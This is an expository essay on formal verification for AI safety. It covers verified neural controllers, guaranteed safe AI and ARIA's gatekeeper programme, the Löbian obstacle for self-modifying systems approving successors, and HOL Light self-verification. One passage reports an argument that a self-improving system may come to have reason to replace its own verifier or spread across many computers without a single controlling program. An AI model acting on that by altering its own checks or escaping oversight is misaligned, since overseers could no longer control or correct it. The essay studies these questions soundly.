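Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, present a language and compiler for proofs of this kind. Their main example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. Let *p* be the car's distance from the centre line, negative on one side and positive on the other. At each time step:

- The speed of the crosswind changes by at most 1.
- The car moves sideways by its own sideways velocity plus the wind speed.
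- A sensor reports *p* with an error of at most 0.25.
- The network receives the current reading *s* and the previous reading *r*, and returns a number *u*, which the software adds to the car's sideways velocity.

The system property is that *p* stays between −3 and 3 forever. The network property is that

if |*s*| ≤ 3.25 and |*r*| ≤ 3.25, then |*u* + 2*s* − *r*| < 1.25.

The limit of 3.25 is the largest reading the sensor can give while the car is on the road. The rest of the formula looks arbitrary, but it follows from the way the car moves. Suppose the car's last two positions were *p*₀ and then *p*₁. If nothing changed, it would move as far again as it has just moved and arrive at 2*p*₁ − *p*₀. A change *d* in the wind and the network's correction *u* both shift it, so its next position is

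*p*₂ = 2*p*₁ − *p*₀ + *d* + *u*.

With a perfect sensor, the network could cancel the first two terms by returning −2*p*₁ + *p*₀. It has only the readings *s* = *p*₁ + *e*₁ and *r* = *p*₀ + *e*₀, where *e*₁ and *e*₀ are the sensor's errors. Let *g* be the amount by which the network's output differs from −2*s* + *r*. Then *u* = −2*s* + *r* + *g*, and substituting this gives

*p*₂ = *d* + *g* − 2*e*₁ + *e*₀.

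The old positions no longer appear. The size of *d* is at most 1, the network property keeps *g* below 1.25, and the two sensor terms contribute at most 0.5 and 0.25. The total is less than 3, so a car that was on the road for the last two steps is still on it at the next. If it starts in the centre with no wind and no sideways velocity, then by induction it never leaves the road.

Daggitt and Kokke's team checked the induction in the proof assistant Agda and used Marabou to prove the network property for a small three-layer network. Neither tool can check the assumptions about the wind and the sensor. If the sensor could be wrong by 0.5, the same sum would allow the car to be 3.75 metres from the centre, and the proof would fail.

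The equations also idealise the car. They limit how fast the wind can change but not how strong it can become. If the wind speed rises by 1 at every step, it reaches 100 after 100 steps, and the modelled car stays on the road by driving sideways into the wind at about 100, which no real car could do. Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy and point out that a real controller would also have to avoid obstacles and reach its destination.

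### Keeping both proofs in the same units

The network doesn't receive its readings in metres. As is usual, the software first rescales them, in this case from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1. A reading of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625, and the condition *u* + 2*s* − *r* ≥ 1.25, which would violate the network property, becomes

16*x*₁ − 8*x*₂ + *u* ≥ 5.25,

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the rescaled readings. Marabou works with this second version and the proof assistant with the first. If someone makes a mistake when translating between them by hand, both proofs can be correct and still not fit together. Daggitt and Kokke's team call the lack of a practical way to connect the two the *embedding gap*.

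In Vehicle, the user writes the network property once, in metres, together with the rescaling formula. The compiler then produces a loss function that trains the network towards the property, the queries for Marabou, and a statement for the proof assistant. The team proved in Agda that the first two translations are sound, but did not prove this for the third. Training with the loss function doesn't guarantee that the network satisfies the property, so the Marabou check is still necessary.

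The proof assistant takes the network property as an assumption without rechecking Marabou's work, so the trusted base includes Marabou and Vehicle's compiler. Vehicle stores a *hash* of the verified network, a short code calculated from the file. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails until they verify the new version. The theorem is about real numbers, so the problems with rounding remain.

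### Four proof assistants and a medical device

The 2026 version of Vehicle can export the network property to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra as well as Agda. Each exporter took fewer than 1,000 lines of code in the compiler, plus a supporting library, and the developers proved the car safe in all four systems. The choice is useful because proof assistants differ greatly in how much mathematics their libraries contain. Agda's standard library has no real numbers, so Vehicle uses fractions there, while Rocq has extensive libraries for derivatives and limits.

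The exported files also differ in how they state the assumed network property, which is an axiom in Rocq and Imandra but a hypothesis in Isabelle that applies only within a named context. The Isabelle form is easier to audit because every theorem that uses the hypothesis has to be proved inside that context. However, the Isabelle and Imandra versions don't yet check the stored hash.

Daggitt and colleagues used the Rocq version for a harder problem, a device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin. The network receives the concentration of the drug in the patient's blood, along with the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and it chooses the next dose. The system property is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit. In a standard simplified model, a single dose *D* produces the following concentration after time *t*:

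*C*(*D*, *t*) = *D* *k*ₐ/(*V*(*k*ₐ − *k*ₑ)) · (exp(−*k*ₑ*t*) − exp(−*k*ₐ*t*)).

Here *V* is the volume of blood, *k*ₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, and *k*ₑ is the rate at which it eliminates it. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The network property is

current concentration + peak concentration from the new dose ≤ safe limit.

The proof assumes that doses are far enough apart for each one to peak before the next. The drug already in the blood can then only decrease, so the total after a new dose never exceeds the left-hand side. Induction extends this to any number of doses. The Rocq proof takes about 1,200 lines, and its authors believe it is the first such proof about a continuously changing system in a general-purpose proof assistant. Marabou proved the network property for a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units.

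A network that always gave a dose of zero would satisfy this specification. The check also covers only some patients. For example, it assumes a temperature between 36.5 and 40 degrees, so it doesn't apply to someone with a fever of 41.

### Certificates that a network proposes

In both examples, people found the argument that made the induction work. If a system is too complicated for people to find one, engineers can instead train a second network to find a suitable function, called a *certificate* because its existence proves that the system is safe or stable.

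A *barrier function* *B* separates the states that a system can reach from the unsafe ones. It must satisfy three conditions:

- *B*(*x*) ≤ 0 for every state *x* in which the system might start.
- *B*(*x*) > 0 for every unsafe state *x*.
- If *B*(*x*) ≤ 0, then *B*(*x*′) ≤ 0 for every state *x*′ that could come next.

Suppose *x* is the difference between a room's temperature and its target. At every step, a heater halves the difference, and then the weather changes it by up to 1 degree in either direction. The room starts within 1 degree of the target, and temperatures more than 4 degrees from the target are unsafe. A network might first produce *B*(*x*) = |*x*| − 1. This fails the third condition, because a room that is 1 degree too warm can become 1.5 degrees too warm. The function |*x*| − 2 works, because the heater reduces a difference of 2 degrees to 1 and the weather adds at most 1,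 so the room always stays within 2 degrees of the target.

A *Lyapunov function* *V* shows that a system settles down at a target state, written as 0. It must satisfy two conditions:

- *V*(0) = 0, and *V*(*x*) > 0 for every other state *x*.
- *V*(*x*′) < *V*(*x*) whenever *x* is not 0 and *x*′ is the next state.

If the weather stopped affecting the room, *V*(*x*) = *x*² would work because it would fall to a quarter of its value at every step. For systems that change continuously, the second condition is that the rate of change of *V* is negative. Engineers normally prove the conditions only in some region around the target. The conclusion then applies to starting states from which the system can't leave that region.

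Training adjusts the certificate, and often the controller as well, until the conditions seem to hold. A verifier then searches the region for a state that violates one of them, and any counterexample is added to the training data. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the guarantee does not depend on trusting the training. TorchLean's very slow experiment with exact float32 arithmetic was a training run of this type.

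Yang, Dai and colleagues trained controllers and Lyapunov functions together in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), and verified them with α,β-CROWN. One of their systems was a drone flying in a vertical plane. Its state has six dimensions: two for position, one for tilt, and three for their rates of change. A drone flying freely in three dimensions has twelve. Dividing each dimension into ten parts gives a million boxes to check for the first drone and a trillion for the second. Verifiers use more efficient methods than checking a uniform grid, but the difficulty still tends to grow very quickly with the number of dimensions.

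Daggitt and Komendantskaya's team object that a safety argument of this type depends on an unverified network. This is a good objection to certificates tested only on sample states. It doesn't apply if a verifier has proved the conditions throughout the region, though a person still learns much less from such a certificate than from the calculation for the car.

When disturbances are random, it may be impossible to certify that an accident will never happen, but a *supermartingale* can give an upper bound on its probability. This is a function *V* that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and is never expected to increase from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting value of *V*. In the same way, a gambler who starts with 1 penny and plays only fair or unfavourable games, without borrowing, has at most a 1% chance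 of ever having £1.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to control much more powerful AI systems this way. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that people could safely use programs written by an AI system that they neither understood nor trusted, as long as it also supplied proofs that a simple program could check. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) set out a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

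- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The car has all three components of guaranteed safe AI. Its world model is the equations for wind, movement and sensor error, its specification is to stay on the road, and its verifier is Marabou and Agda together. Guaranteed safe AI would extend this approach to far more complicated systems and surroundings.

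The largest public attempt to do so is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the framework's first author, was the programme's original director. Ammann's revised plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), describes specifications such as an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. World models would be able to combine ordinary probabilities with uncertainties to which nobody can assign a probability. A finished product might consist of a main controller, a monitor to detect trouble, and a simpler backup controller, with a certificate for all three together.

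### ARIA's programme in late 2026

The programme began in 2024. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so to help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that checks such guarantees first. In 2025 it funded nine teams to prepare applications. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), one of them, SAGEflex, would coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid.

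ARIA has since abandoned much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary commercial models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. In 2026 ARIA cancelled the next round of funding for physical applications but let existing projects finish. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, explains that progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper has also become less likely.

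The programme now concentrates on general proof tools and cybersecurity. A £20 million call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers to fund three to six teams to build software with machine-checked security proofs, and a separate team to attack it. The teams are to work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building, one for the attack and one for review. Projects were due to begin on 1 September 2026, but the latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page doesn't list the winners yet. The whole programme is due to end in late 2027.

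ARIA does not appear to have published a demonstration of the complete gatekeeper process, in which an AI system proposes a controller, proves it safe in a realistic world model, and then runs it. Its published work is more preliminary. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists a new method for coordinating large numbers of devices on the grid, but the listing does not prove that the method is safe. Vehicle's proofs are further along, but they cover much smaller problems. ARIA funds two of Vehicle's developers, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey, to work on the logic behind verified machine learning, but the 2025 Vehicle paper credits a different funder.

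Dalrymple himself has come to think that the science needed to make advanced AI systems reliable is unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He told *The Guardian* so in January 2026, according to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, and thought the next best option was to control the systems and limit the damage.

### Worlds that nobody can model

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the most worrying dangers from AI involve things nobody can model well enough, such as human bodies and societies. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require equations that predict its effects on people. The vancomycin device has such equations, but they treat the body as a single volume of blood. A proof about an AI system that gives political advice would need a model of how millions of people respond to it, and nothing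 close to that exists.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that people should start with narrow domains. Balancing supply and demand on a power grid is a good candidate because the physics is well understood and the potential savings are large. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* puts Britain's balancing costs at more than £3 billion a year. Software is an even better candidate. Dalrymple's first choice for a demonstration was a verified firewall, whose environment consists mainly of the messages it receives. ARIA argues that code's possible behaviour can in principle be described completely, though it admits that even processors' behaviour is often specified only in long, ambiguous prose.

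This reply works for the chosen domains, but it doesn't address many of the dangers Dickson had in mind. Even in cybersecurity, ARIA excludes phishing, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical eavesdropping on hardware. It cites estimates that only 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that don't depend on deceiving people or compromising suppliers. A perfect firewall wouldn't stop someone from using a general AI model to design a pathogen. A narrow guarantee could control that model only if everyone had to use it through a gatekeeper, which ARIA no longer expects to happen soon.

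Ammann suggests that for subjects such as epidemics, where the causes are uncertain, verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. This is a sensible aim for a scientific model, but a consistent model can still be wrong about the disease.

### Quantities that nobody can measure

Dickson also argued that even a good model is useless without accurate information about the current state of the world. The vancomycin proof needs the rate at which a particular patient eliminates the drug, which can fall sharply if the kidneys begin to fail. Daggitt and Komendantskaya's team give a sample command with an absorption rate of 3.5 and an elimination rate of 4.5. If the true elimination rate were half as large, the same dose would produce a peak about 40% higher. The peak would also come later, so the doses might be too close together.

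Engineers can partly deal with this by proving the property for a range of values. The car's proof already does this by covering every sensor error up to 0.25. For the device, they could prove the network property for every elimination rate that a doctor considers possible. But the network would then have to give smaller doses, and if the range were very wide, it could hardly treat anyone. Ranges therefore work well when safety depends on a few quantities that instruments can measure, but poorly when it depends on the detailed state of a brain or an economy.

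A probabilistic bound can be less cautious. Suppose doctors know how elimination rates vary among patients, and a proof shows that the probability of an overdose is at most 1%. If there is also a 5% chance that the model is wrong in some important way, the overall bound on the probability of an overdose rises to 6%, by Adams's rule for adding uncertainties. The proof can't reduce the 5%, and for poorly understood systems the chance that the model is wrong may be much larger than the risk the proof controls. Ammann proposes monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model, which would make undetected errors less likely but, like the monitors for changing data, might react too late.

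### Designing for proof

Changing the system is often easier than proving something difficult about it. For the car, a few lines of ordinary code could replace any network output that isn't within 1.2 of −2*s* + *r* with the nearest value that is. The network property would then hold for every network, even one with random parameters, and Marabou would be unnecessary. The network could still make the ride smoother within that range. Daggitt and colleagues see the central challenge for designers similarly, as making the critical properties provable while letting the network optimise everything else.

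This is the strongest reply because it removes the need to understand the network. It works only when somebody can state a simple rule that keeps the system safe and still lets it be useful. The code that limits the car's steering also depends on the same equations as before, so it wouldn't help if the sensor failed.

### Specifications that nobody can write

In a 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic criticised plans to rely on proof for AI safety. One difficulty is that someone has to write down what counts as harm. This is easy for the car and fairly easy for the vancomycin overdose, though the overdose specification needs a second clause to exclude a device that never treats anyone. For an assistant that answers questions on any subject, the specification would have to separate helpful chemistry lessons from dangerous ones and persuasion from manipulation.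 People can often recognise these differences in particular cases, but nobody knows how to define them in a formula.

Better tools may help people notice what they left out. ARIA's programme plan includes software that would show users edge cases and hidden assumptions, and research on how groups with different preferences could agree on acceptable risks. ARIA also concedes in its call for proposals that a specification may be incomplete and that a list of threats may omit real attacks, so it wants to pay a team to attack the verified software. Such an attack can reveal a missing requirement in a firewall within a week, because the attackers know when they have broken in. Finding missing requirements this way would be much harder for an assistant whose advice might harm people slowly, or in ways they disagreed about. Narrow domains and careful design largely avoid the specification problem,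 but none of the replies solves it for general-purpose AI.

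## Why a system cannot simply trust its own proofs

When engineers retrain the network that steers the car, they run the verifier again before letting the new version drive. A system that rewrote its own software would have to decide for itself whether to run the new version. An obvious rule is that the system (the *parent*) may replace itself with any program (its *successor*) that it can prove safe. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that requiring such proofs for self-modifications could open up new ways of organising self-improving systems, given recent progress in verification and language models.

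Requiring a system to prove its successor safe runs into trouble when the successor must follow the same rule. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) gives the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. The first update's code may be easy to check. But that update can install further updates, so proving it safe means proving that every update it will ever approve is safe too.

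### A clever part and a simple part

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a design for such systems called *suggester-verifier*. It has three parts:

- The *fallback* is a default action, such as doing nothing.
- The *suggester* looks for something better. It can be as complicated as its designers like, and nobody has to trust it.
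- The *verifier* is a simple program that checks proofs.

At each step, the suggester proposes an action and a formal proof that it is at least as good as the fallback. If the proof is valid, the system takes the action. If the proof is invalid or missing, the system uses the fallback. The statement to prove is

EU(*o*, *a*) ≥ EU(*o*, fallback(*o*)),

where *o* is what the system has observed, *a* is the proposed action, and EU is *expected utility*, the expectation of how good the outcome will be. The system never has to calculate either side. It only needs a definition of EU that a proof can use.

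The suggester and verifier divide the work as tactics and the kernel do in a proof assistant. Installing a successor is an action, so it needs the same type of proof as any other action. From here on, "safe" means at least as good as the fallback.

### The argument for approving a successor

Suppose the suggester proposes a successor with the same design, whose verifier accepts proofs in the same theory *T*. (A *theory* is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them.) The parent can't list the successor's actions in advance, because they depend on future observations and on a new suggester that may be much cleverer than the old one. But it could try to argue as follows:

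1. The successor takes an action only if it is the fallback or the verifier has accepted a proof in *T* that the action is safe.
2. The fallback is safe.
3. If *T* proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
4. Therefore, every action that the successor takes is safe.

The parent can prove the first premise by inspecting the successor's code. The second is an assumption about the environment, which we can grant here. The third is the *reflection principle* for *T*. Proofs are strings of symbols, which numbers can encode, so a theory that includes arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs. Writing □*P* for "*T* proves *P*", the third premise is

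□Safe(*a*) → Safe(*a*), for every action *a*.

The parent's builders presumably believe the reflection principle for *T*, or they wouldn't have let the parent act on proofs in *T*. The parent doesn't need the principle for its own actions, because its code takes an action as soon as the verifier accepts the proof. It needs the principle only to prove something about another program that acts on proofs. But the parent's verifier accepts only proofs in *T*, so *T* would have to prove the principle itself.

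### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Kumar's project was difficult because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. For the statement 0 = 1, the reflection principle is □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, this amounts to "*T* does not prove 0 = 1", which means that *T* is consistent. *T* can't prove this, so it can't prove the reflection principle for every statement.

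The parent might seem to have a way out, because it needs the principle only for statements about safety. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, closes it off:

> If *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics. If *T* proved the seemingly harmless claim that the hypothesis is true if it is provable, *T* would also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

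The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about □:

- (a) If *T* proves *A*, then *T* proves □*A*.
- (b) *T* proves that if □(*A* → *B*) and □*A*, then □*B*.
- (c) *T* proves □*A* → □□*A*.

It also uses a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's methods produce a sentence *L* that *T* proves equivalent to □*L* → *P*, or "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*". Now assume that *T* proves □*P* → *P*.

1. By the choice of *L*, *T* proves *L* → (□*L* → *P*).
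2. Applying (a) and then (b) twice, *T* proves □*L* → (□□*L* → □*P*).
3. By (c), *T* proves □*L* → □□*L*. Combining this with step 2, *T* proves □*L* → □*P*.
4. *T* proves □*P* → *P* by assumption, so it proves □*L* → *P*.
5. But □*L* → *P* is equivalent to *L*, so *T* proves *L*.
6. By (a), *T* proves □*L*. By step 4, *T* therefore proves *P*.

Let *P* be the statement that a given action is safe. If the designers add the reflection principle for *P* to *T* as an axiom for every action, then *T* proves that every action is safe, including overwriting the file. The verifier can then no longer reject any action. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, *T* would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy.

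If the designers leave the axiom out, *T* proves the principle only for actions that it already proves safe. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system can't trust itself except when it already knows the answer. A parent that uses ordinary mathematical axioms therefore can't use this argument to approve any successor with the same theory, even an exact copy of itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), and it is still called the *Löbian obstacle*.

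The obstacle also affects an older design, Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, which rewrites itself only after proving that rewriting is better than not rewriting. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine can't prove the consistency of a successor that uses the same theory. It also has trouble evaluating the option of not rewriting itself. It can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent and that its future self might happen to use the inconsistency to "prove" the safety of what is in fact the best possible action. It therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying the same.

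### A program that always waits

Another example shows the danger of too much trust without using Löb's theorem. Suppose a program's only goal is that a certain button gets pressed, and it doesn't matter when. At each step the program can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in exactly the same situation one step later. If it trusts its future self, it can argue as follows:

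> If I wait, then at the next step I will either press the button or have proved that it will get pressed anyway. Either way, the button gets pressed, so it is fine to wait.

The same argument is available at every later step, so the program never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*. With ordinary axioms, the program can't complete the argument, because it can't infer that the button will get pressed from the fact that its future self has proved it. If its fallback is to press the button, it then presses it. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents a real mistake, and a good solution must still prevent it.

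### Descending trust

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let *T*₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the axiom that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, which is called the reflection principle for *T*₀. *T*₂ adds the reflection principle for *T*₁, and so on. A parent that uses *T*₇ can approve a successor that uses *T*₆, because *T*₇ includes the reflection principle for *T*₆. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, since no theory in the list proves its own soundness.

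The drawback is that the chain of successors ends. A system that starts with *T*₇ can rewrite itself seven times before it reaches *T*₀ and can't approve another successor this way. Kumar and Fallenstein start from *T*₁₀₀ in their slides, and a system could start at a million, but if it rewrote itself every second, it would use up those levels in under twelve days. Each successor is also slightly weaker than its parent. This may matter little in practice, because ordinary facts about programs rarely depend on the axioms a successor lacks.

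Some chains don't end. Fallenstein and Soares cite a 2013 result of Fallenstein's that gives an infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves only true statements and trusts the next. This trust covers only statements of the form "for every time *n*, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each case. It covers "the file is intact at every time *n*" but not "somebody eventually presses the button". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also gave two constructions of endless chains in which, according to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), no program falls below a level of deductive power fixed at the start.

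### Model polymorphism

*Model polymorphism*, which earlier papers called parametric polymorphism, lets every program in the chain use the same theory. The theory includes a symbol κ, which stands for a whole number, zero or more, that the axioms don't specify. Instead of full trust, *T* has this principle for every formula φ:

if κ > 0, then for every *n*, □φ(*n*) → φ(*n*) with κ replaced by κ − 1.

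If *T* proves a claim that mentions κ, a program may rely on the claim for the next smaller value of κ.

This doesn't make *T* inconsistent if its other axioms are true, as we can show by taking one value of κ at a time. If κ = 0, the principle doesn't apply, so everything that *T* proves is true when κ = 0. That makes the principle true when κ = 1, so everything that *T* proves is true when κ = 1, and so on for every whole number. *T* proves "if κ > 0, then *T* is consistent", but it can't prove that κ > 0, so it never proves its own consistency outright.

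Now require a program that acts at time *t* to prove that its action is safe through time *t* + κ. A successor that acts at time *t* + 1 has to prove safety through time *t* + 1 + κ. Replacing κ with κ − 1 turns this into safety through time *t* + κ, which is exactly what the parent needs. Kumar and Fallenstein state the result in roughly this form, for κ > 0:

□(*a* is safe through time *t* + 1 + κ) → *a* is safe through time *t* + κ.

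If κ = 0, the parent has to prove safety only through time *t*. The successor hasn't acted by then, so the parent doesn't need to trust it.

Suppose that κ is in fact 3 and the first program acts at time 0. It has to show that its action is safe through time 3, and its argument depends on three successors:

| Program | Acts at time | Value of κ | Safe through time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
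| Second | 1 | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

At each step, κ falls by one and the clock advances by one, so every program's claim covers the same period. When κ reaches 0, the fourth program must prove only that its own action does no harm at time 3.

The chain of programs doesn't end there, because these are the values of κ in the first program's argument. When the second program justifies its own action, it again leaves κ unspecified, and if κ is 3, its guarantee runs through time 4. Someone outside the system can also see that the first program's argument works for every value of κ, and conclude that the system is safe forever.

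The system can't draw that conclusion itself. It can't even prove that κ is more than 0, so the guarantee it can prove may cover only the present step. This prevents the button program from procrastinating. If it has to prove that the button gets pressed by time *t* + κ, it can't justify waiting. But the program also can't put off a task for a good reason.

Fallenstein and Kumar have implemented a version of model polymorphism in the HOL4 proof assistant. The existing solutions deal with both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a workshop on the subject, calls them "by no means satisfactory".

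### Checking the successor directly

A parent doesn't need a reflection principle when the successor is simple enough for the parent to verify its behaviour directly. For example, if a successor's code can only write to one folder, the parent can prove that it never overwrites a file anywhere else, without analysing how the successor chooses what to write.

According to the abstract in *New report* (2015), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a system can't predict in detail what a much more capable successor will do, because if it could, it would already be as smart as the successor. It can therefore reason only abstractly about a stronger reasoner, which MIRI calls the *Vingean principle*. *Vingean Reflection*, the report by Fallenstein and Soares that the abstract describes, uses the term *Vingean reflection* for this kind of reasoning about one's own future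 versions.

The Alignment Forum's entry *Vingean reflection* uses chess as an example. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, couldn't predict its moves, or they could have played as well as it did. But they knew how it searched for moves, so they had good reason to believe its moves would tend to win. Similarly, a parent system can prove things about "every action that the successor takes", but it can't name the actions. If all it knows about them is that each comes with a proof of safety, it needs the reflection principle to conclude that they are safe.

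A better version of the objection would restrict what the system may change. Fallenstein and Kumar describe an operating system that accepts an update only if there is a proof that the new version is safe until it is itself replaced, and the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, is either unchanged or absent. People then have to establish only once, from outside the system, that the checker is sound and that what it proves is true, so the system never has to prove this about itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency* similarly suggests letting the second program think but not act, so that the first still approves every action.

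Keeping the verifier fixed is probably the right answer for most systems that people would want to build soon, because the suggester can still improve without limit. However, the system can then never adopt a better verifier or a different overall design. Fallenstein and Soares argue that a self-improving system may eventually have reason to make such a change, for example to spread itself over many computers without a single program controlling them.

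### Adding stronger axioms

If *T* can't prove its own reflection principle, adding axioms doesn't solve the problem, because the larger theory needs a reflection principle for itself and Löb's theorem applies to that theory too.

Fallenstein and Kumar's work illustrates this problem in HOL, the logic of their proof assistant. HOL can't prove that its own theorems are true. Proving this takes an extra assumption, that there is a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*, an infinite size so large that the standard axioms of set theory can't prove it exists. A parent that makes this assumption can approve a successor that uses plain HOL. To approve a successor that makes the same assumption, the parent must assume two such cardinals. In general, a parent must assume *n* + 1 of them to trust a successor that assumes *n*.

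Adding axioms is therefore another form of descending trust, with the levels counted from the bottom. Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied sequences of theories that continue past every finite level, but a system that steps down through such a sequence still reaches the bottom after finitely many steps. The new axioms also become part of the trusted base. Set theorists often work with such assumptions, so the risk of a contradiction is probably small, but confidence in the axioms does not add another level once the system reaches the bottom.

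### Reasoning without proofs

People trust their own future judgement without proving anything, and an AI system might do the same. MIRI concedes that real systems are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defends proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time. Fallenstein and Soares add that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, though a poor one for the physical world. A system that rewrites itself many times also needs very high confidence in each rewrite. By Adams's rule, if each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of going badly wrong, no guarantee is left after 1,000 rewrites.

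Löb's theorem also applies to any notion of belief that satisfies conditions (a) to (c) and allows a sentence like *L*. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of rational agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, become inconsistent when one adds such sentences. It proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

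In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle from Löb's theorem doesn't apply to systems that reason probabilistically, and they sketch conditions under which systems that maximise expected utility would preserve their properties over time. But avoiding Löb's theorem doesn't guarantee that the trust is justified. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier system by Paul Christiano and others, which uses probabilities in place of proofs, falls into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. The argument for waiting needs only enough trust in the future self's reasoning, whether or not that reasoning consists of proofs.

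## Self-verification carried out in theorem provers

A proof assistant is a program, so people can try to verify it with another proof assistant or with itself. Gödel's theorem implies that a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. But it can prove that a slightly weaker version of itself is consistent, or, with an added assumption, that the original logic is consistent. Researchers have used both methods on working provers.

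### A weaker copy or a stronger assumption

Harrison (2006), in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, used HOL Light, a proof assistant whose kernel is only about 400 lines long, to verify a model of that kernel. HOL stands for higher-order logic, and several proof assistants use versions of it. He proved two results:

- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with one extra axiom proves that HOL is consistent.

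Building a *model* of a logic is one way to prove that the logic is consistent. A model gives each type a set of possible values, which makes each statement true or false. If every rule of the logic leads from true statements to true statements, the logic can never prove a false one.

HOL starts with two types, truth values and "individuals", and for any two types there is a type of functions from one to the other. Under the axiom of infinity, there are infinitely many individuals. Without it, a model can have just one individual, and then every type is finite. For example, there are 4 functions from truth values to truth values, and 16 from those 4 to truth values. All these finite sets fit inside one infinite set, and HOL can prove that an infinite set exists.

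With the axiom of infinity, the model must be much larger. There are more yes-or-no functions on the individuals than there are individuals, more yes-or-no functions on those functions, and so on without end. HOL can't prove that any set is large enough to hold all these levels, so Harrison adds an axiom that one exists. The added axiom isn't controversial, because ordinary set theory proves it.

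Harrison argues that the first result is useful even though nobody uses HOL without the axiom of infinity, because almost all implementation bugs in HOL provers have involved renaming variables, and such bugs produce a contradiction with or without the axiom. For example, HOL allows two variables to share the name *x* if they have different types. Let *f* be the function that takes a truth value *x* and always returns another variable *x*, of some unspecified type. Then *f*(*t*) = *x* for every truth value *t*. Now suppose a user sets the unspecified type to the type of truth values. Unless the kernel renames one of the variables, they become the same variable and *f* returns its input. The theorem then becomes *t* = *x* for every *t*, which implies that true = false. Harrison proved that the renaming method in his model of the kernel is correct.

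A bug in HOL Light could have let it accept an invalid proof of its own correctness. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would affect this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle, which works differently internally and probably doesn't have the same bugs.

The proof left out the rules for defining new constants and types. It also treated the kernel's code as a set of mathematical functions, which ignores some features of OCaml, the language HOL Light is written in. Harrison knew of one real problem of this kind, which was that OCaml programs could change a string after creating it, so the kernel's protection of its types and terms was imperfect.

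### From the rules to a running kernel

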